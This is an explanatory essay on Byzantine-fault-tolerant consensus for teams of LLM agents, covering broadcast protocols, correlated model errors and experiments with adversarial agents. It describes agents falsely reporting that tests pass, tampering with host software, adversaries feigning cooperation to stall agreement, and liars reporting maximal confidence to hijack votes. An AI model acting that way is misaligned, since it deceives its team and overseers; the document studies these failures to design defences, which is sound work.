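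Broadcasting every message this way stops D from telling A and B different things. D might still broadcast a message that doesn't follow from the protocol, such as a proposal that nobody's preferences support. Each agent therefore accepts a message only after accepting earlier messages that could have led a correct agent to send it. D can then do little more than stay silent or start with a misleading preference.

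Ben-Or's round can be adapted for four agents, one of which lies, by adding a step at the start and sending every message by reliable broadcast. In the extra step, each agent sends its preference, waits until it has accepted three preferences, and switches to the most common version among them. If A, B and C all start out preferring the old version, this step prevents D from changing their preferences. The agents then exchange their updated preferences and their proposals as before, and any agent that finds no proposal flips a coin. Reliable broadcast prevents D from showing different proposals to different agents, so conflicting decisions remain impossible for the same reason as in Ben-Or's protocol.

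With a *shared coin*, every agent that needs a flip in a given round gets the same result. If they all need one, they all adopt the same version. If some have adopted a proposed version instead, the coin matches it half the time. Either way, the correct agents have at least an even chance of starting the next round with the same version. The chance that they still disagree after ten rounds is at most 1 in 1,024, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue, so they reach agreement with probability 1. They would also agree eventually with separate coins, but Correia, Veronese and colleagues (2010) note in *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems* that protocols with separate coins typically need an exponential number of steps on average.

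The coin must stay secret until a correct agent has finished collecting proposals. If D knew the result earlier and could also influence message delays, it could try to steer the others towards the opposite version. Correia and colleagues trace the shared coin to work by Michael Rabin in 1983. An operator can set up the coin by giving each host signed shares of random bits in advance, so that any two hosts can reconstruct the next bit together but none can do so alone. Other designs replace the operator with cryptography, which requires some additional computation.

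### Running the protocols in the host software

The software that hosts each agent can count echoes and flip coins, so the language model doesn't have to. The host can treat whatever the model writes as the content of a message. Suppose D's model writes that it prefers the old version. D's host signs the text together with a sequence number and broadcasts it. Without the sequence number, someone could reuse an agent's signed vote from an earlier decision. The other hosts run the protocol and show their models only the statements they have accepted. Engineers can adopt these protocols unchanged because the proofs don't depend on what the messages are about.

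This also changes which faults count towards $f$. If D's model writes nonsense but its host follows the protocol, D still counts as a correct process in the broadcast. Even if all four models wrote falsehoods, four correct hosts would agree on what each model had written. D's host is faulty if it has a bug or if the model uses its tools to tamper with the host. The signing key should therefore be kept where the agent's shell commands can't read it.

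Castro and Liskov showed that such protocols can be fast enough for ordinary use. They packaged theirs as a software library and used it to build a file system with replicas (copies of the service on different machines) that was only 3% slower than a standard file system without them. In normal operation, the protocol authenticates messages with message authentication codes, which are faster to compute than public-key signatures. It uses public-key cryptography only when there are faults. The protocol needs $3f+1$ replicas to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, and it never relies on timing for safety. To guarantee that clients eventually get a reply, it assumes that delays don't keep growing too fast forever.

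The protocol requires deterministic replicas, which language models generally are not, so an engineer can't expect four copies of an agent to produce matching outputs. The protocol is better suited to the software around the agents, such as the task list or the queue of changes waiting to be merged. A model's output then enters as a request, and the replicas process all requests in the same order.

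M can use such a service without trusting any particular host. If M asks all four hosts which database version the team chose, it can accept an answer once two of them give it, because at least one of the two is correct. Clients in Castro and Liskov's protocol likewise wait for $f+1$ matching replies.

These protocols offer little protection if all the hosts can fail together. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and suggest giving each one different code, a different operating system and a different administrator. Four hosts on one laptop don't meet that assumption. A team of agents that all run under one trusted orchestrator probably doesn't need these protocols, because the orchestrator can write every message to a single log that all the agents read.

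### Agreement on a statement doesn't make it true

Suppose D reports that the payment tests pass, although it never ran them. If D sends the same report to everyone, all the other agents accept it, and reliable broadcast has worked as intended. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solutions ensure only that all processors use the same value. They recommend several separate devices for important inputs, which here would mean that A and B run the tests too. Castro and Liskov similarly warn that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file, and every correct replica will store it.

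The guarantee is also weaker when the agents have more than two options. A common condition is that if all correct agents propose the same value, they must decide on it. With only two options, the group therefore always picks one that some correct agent proposed. But if the agents can design the database layer freely, A, B, C and D may each propose a different design. Because the correct agents disagree, the condition allows any outcome, including D's sabotaged design. Correia and colleagues describe a stricter definition, under which the group never chooses a value that only faulty agents proposed, though it may choose none of the proposals. Since models rarely produce identical text, a group voting on free-form answers under this definition would often choose none of them.

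Another option is to restrict which values are admissible. Civit and colleagues mention blockchain systems that accept a decision only if it passes a check anyone can carry out, such as whether a transaction has a valid signature. For a software team, each host could run a fixed test suite on a clean copy of the repository and refuse to support any change that fails. The tests must give every host the same result, or correct hosts could disagree about whether a change is admissible. This rule would block a change that breaks the payment tests, whatever D said about it, but not a poor design that passes them. If A, B and C all misread the specification in the same way, they could still outvote D even when D is right.

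## Do the fault limits hold when agents share a model?

If A, B, C and D all run the same model, three of them may well misread the specification in the same way, and no theorem rules this out. A group of $3f+1$ agents can withstand any $f$ faulty members, whatever made them faulty and whether or not the faults are independent. The proofs assume that no more than $f$ members are faulty, and an operator has to judge whether that is realistic.

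A group of seven agents voting on whether a database migration is safe can withstand two faulty agents. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, three or more are wrong in about 2.6% of votes. If the agents always err together, all seven are wrong in 10% of votes. The table adds a case in between, where half of each agent's errors come from questions that every agent gets wrong.

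| Chance that more than $f$ agents are wrong | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 agents, $f=2$ | 2.6% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 31 agents, $f=10$ | 0.013% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding agents makes the group much safer when their errors are independent, but it never brings the risk below 5% when the errors are partly shared.

A model's wrong answer doesn't disrupt reliable broadcast, but it does harm when the group treats matching answers as evidence that they are right. Agents can also misbehave together. Tieman and Markou (2026) note in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that hundreds of agents took part in unapproved harmful activity in the 2026 Hugging Face hack, and that few refused.

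### Separately written programs

Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Voting makes the result much more reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs do.

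Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

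About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder, leading different people to make the same mistakes there. They cautioned that they had tested only one application, and that voting could still help, though less than the theory predicts. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

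Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently at very high reliability. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence implies that all three fail together once in a trillion runs, which is too rare for anyone to check by testing.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. They paired 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. An especially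 common mistake was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and voting removed most of its effect. Voting did much less against shared mistakes. A group fails only when at least two of its members fail on the same input, and nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs each.

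### Language models that err together

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ models have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, the models carry about as much information as

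$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Many of the items were ones on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the largest study of joint failures. It tested 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open-weight models, and measured β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that always returns one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to a single model, can be right on at most a share $1-\beta$ of the questions, because every model gets the rest wrong.

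| | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Best single model | Ceiling ($1-\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

Joint failures are few, so the percentages are uncertain. For mathematics, the 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure, and stronger models have come out since.

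The science result depends on the question format. When Chen asked 79 of the questions without answer options, there were 10 that every model got wrong, compared with none in the multiple-choice version. With many models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess right. Coding agents mostly do open-ended work, so the free-response result is probably more relevant to them.

For a voting protocol, β is only the extreme case. A group of 67 can tolerate 22 faulty agents, so 23 wrong answers exceed the limit. However, Chen counted wrong answers whether or not they matched. If the wrong answers all differ, none gets enough votes, and the group fails to decide instead of deciding wrongly.

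Researchers usually report how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models, but Chen shows that these correlations don't determine β for three or more models. Take three agents that are each wrong half the time. In the first team, either zero or two agents are wrong, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. In the second, either one or three are wrong, and those four combinations are also equally likely. The errors of any two agents are independent in both teams, but all three agents are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second team and never in the first. M therefore has to test the whole team on the same questions, with known answers, to learn how often its agents fail together.

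### Do different models help?

Using different models should make agents' errors less correlated, but it may help less when the models are more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models, which are the ones an operator would want to use.

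Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two models with error rates of 10%, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both err together from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

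Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations within and across model families, using 15 open-weight models and simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activations. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families did so 8.9% of the time. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

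Tieman and Markou selected models by how differently they produce text rather than by developer. They took responses from 38 models to the same prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, after correcting for length and the characters used. Groups of five models selected this way gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. This is a useful gain, but the models are still far from independent, and the tests covered only questions with short answers, not agents that use tools.

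Diversity can also reduce accuracy, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen compared every trio from a pool of 15 models with that trio's best member. On a hard benchmark, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member. But among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points. An operator who wants diversity should therefore probably choose models of similar ability, even though this leaves fewer to choose from.

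M can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with a claim and its negation. For example, M could ask A and B whether a migration keeps every row and, separately, whether it loses at least one. If both agents answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both wrongly answer that no rows are lost, M can't detect the error because their answers are consistent. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers.

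### When correct answers differ

Voting can also fail when every agent is correct. Suppose A and B review the payment code and find the same bug. A writes "Reject: a refund can run twice", and B writes "Don't merge, refunds aren't protected against duplicates". A protocol that compares texts, or hashes of texts, counts these as different answers. If M waits for two matching replies, it may never get them. Reliable broadcast avoids this because the hosts only echo copies of one sender's text.

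Knight and Leveson faced a simpler version of this problem: correct programs can round numbers differently, so they gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, this function caused some disagreements, because two formulas that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different results near the threshold. A tolerance also doesn't sort answers into clear groups, since A's answer may be close to B's, and B's to C's, while A's and C's are far apart.

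Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol that tries to certify agreement on meaning. They tested it on 50 claims about climate, with ten agents of which two were dishonest. Each agent submits a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient"), the evidence it used and an explanation. The protocol then works as follows:

1. It takes the most common verdict and stops without a result if fewer than five agents chose it. In general, it needs $2f+1$.
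2. It converts these agents' proposals into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. If at least five lie within a set distance of a central one, the agents sign a *semantic commit*, which records the verdict and a summary of the embeddings.
3. Otherwise, if the verdict leads by at least one vote, they sign a *verdict commit*, which records only the verdict.
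4. If neither is possible, the protocol aborts.

Every certificate has five signatures, at least three of them from honest agents. Honest agents with the same proposals should reach the same outcome if their computers produce identical embeddings. But reliable broadcast alone doesn't ensure that they have the same proposals at any given moment, because one agent may still be waiting for a message that another has received.

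None of this guarantees that the certified verdict is the one most honest agents chose. In one test, five honest agents chose "insufficient" and three chose "support". The two dishonest agents also chose "support", tying the vote five to five. The protocol broke ties in favour of "support", so it certified the honest minority's verdict. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote for semantic commits too.

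A lead of three would give a guarantee, because two dishonest agents can't create it alone. With this rule, the protocol produced a result on 64% to 72% of tasks, compared with 88% to 92% when a lead of one was enough. Checking the explanations adds nothing to the guarantee, because ensuring an honest majority from similar explanations alone would take at least seven similar proposals with the same verdict. At most three agents could then support any other verdict, so the lead would already be at least four, which exceeds the required three.

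The protocol also can't detect unsound reasoning. In a ten-task pilot, the dishonest agents gave the same verdict as most honest agents but supported it with corrupted reasoning. The protocol certified a result in every round, and every certified result included corrupted reasoning. No distance limit would have separated corrupted explanations from honest ones well, because the honest ones varied too much. A tenth of them were at least 0.99 radians from the honest centre, while the typical attack was 0.58 to 0.85 radians away.

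In a larger test, a simple measure of shared words caught 38% to 80% of the attacks, compared with 0% to 8% for embeddings, while rejecting 5% of honest proposals. An attacker could probably defeat this measure by copying the honest agents' vocabulary.

Changing the output format helped more than changing the measure. When Xu and colleagues limited answers to six words, the typical honest answer was 0.02 radians from the centre instead of 0.43, while the attacks stayed about as far away as before. Honest answers that short are nearly identical, so an ordinary text comparison is almost enough. For the database decision, the hosts could ask each agent for a version number and keep its explanation separate.

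Even then, a certificate shows only that enough agents gave similar answers. In these experiments, all the agents ran GPT-4o-mini with different prompts, so an error they shared could pass every check.

### Misread prompts

kirancodes, who counts an agent that misreads its prompt as Byzantine, concludes that consensus is impossible if more than $(n-1)/3$ agents do so. The classification makes sense when the prompt has one correct reading. But if a prompt asks for "returns within 30 days", A and B may count from the order and C and D from the delivery. Neither reading contradicts the prompt, so nobody can say which agents are faulty until the user explains.

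The conclusion is also too strong. The impossibility proof needs agents that can tell different agents different things, but an agent that has misread the prompt will usually report the same mistaken view to everyone. Even if all four agents misread the prompt, they can agree on what to build, though it will be the wrong thing. The limit on $f$ doesn't protect against this, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead every agent that reads it. kirancodes concedes that voting is unlikely to work for software because there are so many possible programs.

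More practically, the same post suggests using tests, static analysis and formal verification to turn misreadings into crashes. If D's payment code fails a required test, the host refuses to submit it. To the other agents, D then looks like an agent that has stopped, and a group needs only $2f+1$ members to withstand $f$ stopped agents. D can also correct its code and try again, in which case it was only slow.

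This works only for errors that the checks detect. A type checker would detect that A's database function returns text where C expects a number, but not that D counts the 30 days from the wrong date. In both N-version experiments, 21 of the programs that had passed the acceptance tests later failed on other inputs. The checks also have to run outside D's control, or D could falsely report a pass.

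Checks help even when all the agents make the same mistake. If none of their code passes, the team releases nothing, and a person can investigate. This is usually better than releasing wrong code that all four agents approved. But if the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the prompt the same way in both, and the wrong code will pass.

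## What happens when LLM agents try to agree?

In the agreement protocols above, ordinary software counts the votes and decides when the group has finished. Many agent teams have no such software. The models are prompted to discuss a question until they agree, so each model has to judge which answer the others support and whether the discussion is over. Several experiments show how well this works and how much a protocol that runs outside the models can improve it.

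### Groups that talk until they agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents an easy task: settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A round went as follows:

1. Every agent sent all the others a number and a short justification.
2. Every agent read the proposals and voted to stop or to continue.
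3. The game ended if at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop. After 50 rounds, it ended without a result.

A result was valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

Of 600 runs without an adversary, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and groups running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

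Some prompts warned that Byzantine agents might be present, although there were none. Without this warning, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%, and the groups agreed in half the time. An operator who warns about Byzantine agents may therefore stall discussions even when none are present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They prompted the adversaries to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. A single adversary made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule probably contributed to the timeouts, because with four adversaries in a group of twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round unless an adversary also voted to stop.

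M can't infer much from such a stall, because even with the better model and no warning, about a quarter of the entirely honest groups failed to reach a valid result.

Ordinary software can easily solve the task without adversaries by having every host adopt the smallest number announced in the first round. The failures therefore show how these models respond to this prompt rather than what a group of agents can achieve.

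No rule could guarantee a valid result when there were adversaries. If nine agents announce nine different numbers, nothing shows which one came from the adversary. The hosts could still guarantee that all honest agents choose the same number, because an adversary in this experiment had to send everyone the same message.

### Discarding extreme values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents and a growing number of adversaries, all using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some adversaries pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. The game lasted a fixed number of rounds, and the group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end. Some algorithm can make fifteen honest agents agree despite seven adversaries, according to the $n \geq 3f+1$ limit, but the prompted agents often failed with two.

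A classical filter from research on approximate agreement solved most of the problem. Before an agent chooses its next number, software sorts the numbers it has received, removes the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and passes only the rest to the model.

The filter works because a liar's number can survive only if it falls between two honest ones. If it survives, the software has removed $f$ numbers that are at least as large. At most $f$ of these $f+1$ numbers, counting the liar's own, can come from liars, so at least one of the removed numbers is honest. By the same argument, at least one honest number is as small or smaller.

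The table shows how often the honest agents agreed, in ten runs per figure. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | 2 adversaries, no filter | 2 adversaries, filter | 4 adversaries, no filter | 4 adversaries, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

More time didn't help the unfiltered groups. With six adversaries, they failed in every run, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

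The filter kept working even with more adversaries than the theory allows, but only because these adversaries pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers inside the range of the honest agents' numbers. In a sparser network, where each agent heard only from its neighbours, groups without the filter often agreed even with up to four adversaries, and the filter made little difference.

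The filter also helped when there were no adversaries, raising agreement from 60% to 100% with $f$ set to 6. Removing six numbers from each end leaves the model only two or three to look at. Much of the benefit probably comes from leaving the model less to decide, in which case it might work just as well for the host to pick the middle number itself.

This approach requires values that can be ordered. A, B, C and D could use it to agree on a timeout or a cost estimate, but there is no "largest" design for a database layer.

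### Larger groups and newer models

The models in both experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Earlier work had already found that the size of group that can agree depends heavily on the model. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two arbitrary options. One randomly selected agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's current choices and then made its own. Let $m$ be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

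$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the agents favour the first option, so $m = 0.2$. If β is 3, the next agent chooses that option with probability 77%, and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the lead tends to shrink. A lasting majority requires β to be above 1, and full agreement requires a somewhat higher value that rises slowly with the size of the group.

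For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

A later analysis, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognised a strong majority in a list of any length, but recognised a weak one less reliably as the list grew. If that is the whole explanation, the host could solve the problem by counting the choices and giving the model the totals. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, and link the effect to the social setting the prompt describes.

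*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) is the most informative test of a newer model. Thirty-six agents had up to 50 rounds to all choose the same colour, red or blue. Half preferred each colour, and each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. If they succeeded, each agent earned £0.20 if the colour was its preferred one and £0.15 if not. If they failed, nobody earned anything.

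ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games under the same six conditions. The open models also played under other conditions, including some where agents could message the whole group, and agreed in 165 of 2,160 games overall.

ChatGPT's success depended on the network. The table gives the number of games, out of 30, in which it reached agreement.

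| Network | Agents can message neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected agents | 30 | 28 |
| Small world (most agents a few links apart) | 30 | 23 |
| Nine tight groups of four | 18 | 0 |

In the third network, a group of four can settle on red while the next group settles on blue, so an agent that follows the majority of its neighbours has no reason to switch. Messages helped because ChatGPT used them to describe parts of the network the receiver couldn't see, such as a larger blue cluster.

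A newer model can agree far more often than the small ones, even when the agents' interests partly conflict. But the colour game had no adversaries, and software ended it as soon as all the colours matched, whereas agents in the number game had to recognise that they had agreed and vote to stop. Jones and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's tendency to give way might be undesirable in a group of misaligned agents.

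### Trusting the most confident agent

When a question has a correct answer, a group can try to give more weight to agents that are likely to be right. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a protocol called CP-WBFT, which does this using confidence scores:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1. In one version, the model states the score itself. In the other, a small classifier computes it from the model's internal activations.
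2. Each agent compares its score with its neighbours' scores and adopts an answer that has a higher score than its own.
3. The group selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

In tests with seven agents, six of them labelled Byzantine, the classifier version raised average accuracy from 14% to 100% when all the agents could communicate directly. The version that used self-reported confidence reached a final accuracy of 90% on mathematics questions and 30% on questions about safe behaviour.

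Zheng and colleagues present this as exceeding the classical limit of fewer than one third faulty agents, but their test was much easier than the classical problem. The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the protocol and didn't fake their confidence. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. At an initial accuracy of 14%, or one in seven, only one agent on average had the right answer, and the classifier had to find it.

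A liar can report a confidence of 1.0. Every agent with a lower score then adopts its answer in step 2, and that answer also has the highest possible average in step 3. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes tests of this attack on the self-reported version. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one liar among seven fully connected agents reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 78% to 0%. The classifier version would be harder to fool if a trusted operator ran all the models, but a dishonest host could still report a false score.

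### Letting the receiver judge

Self-Anchored Consensus, the protocol that the same paper proposes, ignores what agents report about themselves. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. It then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score each answer it receives.
3. It finds the answers that score lower than its own and discards up to $F$ of the lowest, where $F$ is the number of unreliable neighbours it should withstand.
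4. It shows its model the remaining answers and their scores, and asks for a revised answer.

The network needs enough links that information can still spread after every agent has discarded $F$ neighbours.

One test used 100 mathematics problems and a group of four GPT-4o-mini agents, two weaker honest agents and one liar. The majority of the honest agents was right 78% to 79% of the time. With CP-WBFT, that majority was right 38% to 49% of the time. In a larger test with open models, the weaker agents improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, while the strong ones gained about three percentage points.

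A newer test used four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three lying agents on problems from another competition, HMMT. Each honest agent solved every problem before the discussion. Afterward, the honest agents were right on 93% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time and taken seven model calls per problem, compared with 91 for six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus.

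The $n \geq 3f+1$ limit allows at most two liars among seven agents. The protocol can work with three because each agent can partly check a mathematical answer for itself, whereas the theorem also covers arbitrary choices, where there is nothing to check. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the protocol doesn't guarantee that the honest agents end with the same answer.

The filter's guarantee applies to the scores, which a model assigns. An overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. If the agents share a blind spot, they may all give the same wrong answer a high score.

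### Choosing the best answer without a leader

Some protocols have one agent propose an answer and the others vote on it. A dishonest leader can waste a whole round, and the group may accept a mediocre proposal although another agent has a better one. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, avoid this with DecentLLMs, which divides the agents into workers and evaluators:

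1. Each worker answers the question without seeing the other answers, and sends its answer to all evaluators by reliable broadcast.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for example for factual and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators send each other their scores by reliable broadcast.
4. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of the score lists, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The answer with the highest resulting score wins.

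Once the evaluators have the same lists, step 4 is ordinary arithmetic and gives them all the same result.

DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Jo and Park estimated that voting on a leader's proposal would give 64 correct answers with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. They didn't run those voting systems, but assumed that the leader would propose an answer just good enough to win the vote, which favours DecentLLMs. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of the number of dishonest agents.

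In another test, Jo and Park took one question with eight honest evaluators and added dishonest evaluators that gave full marks to a dishonest worker's answer and zero to every other answer. DecentLLMs still chose an honest worker's answer with six dishonest evaluators but not with seven, even though seven out of fifteen is a minority.

The reason is that the dishonest evaluators all submitted the same scores while the honest ones disagreed. The geometric median can equal a list of scores submitted by seven evaluators if the other eight lists lie in sufficiently different directions from it. Adding up the five scores in each list and taking the ordinary median of the totals would have been safer here. With the totals Jo and Park report for this question, a correct answer would still have won despite seven dishonest evaluators.

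### Running a protocol around the models

These designs leave different decisions to the models. In the number game, the model chooses the next value, interprets the other agents' messages and votes on when to stop. With the filter, software removes some of the input, but the model still chooses the value. In DecentLLMs, models write and score the answers, and software makes the decision. A proof about a protocol covers only the steps that software carries out, unless the proof also includes assumptions about the models.

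Aegean, the protocol in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, needs such an assumption. It works under partial synchrony and tolerates crashes, but not lies:

1. A leader sends the task to all agents and waits for answers from a majority.
2. It sends these answers, with their reasoning, to all agents and asks for revised ones.
3. It repeats step 2 until enough agents have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds. It then returns that answer and cancels any model calls still running.

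If the leader stops responding, the agents elect another, which learns from a majority where to continue, as in Paxos.

Waiting for only a majority of agents saves a lot of time. On AIME problems with three different models, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round on average, the middle one 29.4 and the slowest 370.6. A leader that needs two of the three answers can continue after about 30 seconds instead of about six minutes. Across four benchmarks, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5% of theirs.

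The paper also proves that answers never get worse from round to round, but the proof assumes that an agent's revised answer is at least as good as the best answer it has seen. The paper's own test contradicts this assumption. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 70% of the AIME problems and shared its solutions with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, still short of 70%, so it must have rejected or garbled many correct solutions.

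The proof that Aegean eventually returns an answer also has a gap. It assumes the leader can return an answer after two rounds of revision. If the operator also requires several agents to agree for several rounds, Aegean might never return an answer, because the agents could keep changing theirs.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) offers a more modest guarantee. It presents a language in which a programmer specifies which agent sends what to whom. In one example, two models exchange diagnoses until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. The language guarantees that the agents can't deadlock, with each waiting for a message that the other will never send. It doesn't guarantee that every model call will finish, so the host still needs timeouts.

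### From rounds to unbounded delays

Most of these experiments ran in rounds in which every message arrived on time. The table lists the timing each one used or assumed, and whether an agent could send conflicting messages to different receivers.

| Experiment or protocol | Timing | Conflicting messages |
|---|---|---|
| Number game | Rounds | Forbidden |
| Number game with filter | Rounds | None, since each agent broadcasts one number |
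| Colour game | Rounds | Possible in private messages, but no adversaries |
| CP-WBFT | Rounds | Not tested |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Rounds | Allowed in theory, not tested |
| DecentLLMs | Known limit on delays | Reliable broadcast blocks them |
| Aegean | Partial synchrony | Excluded, since agents can only crash |

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study acted one at a time, but each saw an up-to-date list of the others' choices, so no information was late.

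The failures in these experiments carry over to asynchronous groups better than the successes do. An asynchronous network may happen to deliver every message on time, so a group that fails when messages arrive on time can also fail on an asynchronous network. Late messages may still cause failures in a group that succeeds in rounds.

Voting to stop, for example, becomes riskier when messages can arrive late. Agent A may see that everyone has proposed 17 and vote to stop before it receives a message in which agent B switches to 20. In the number game, by contrast, every agent voted on the same complete set of proposals.

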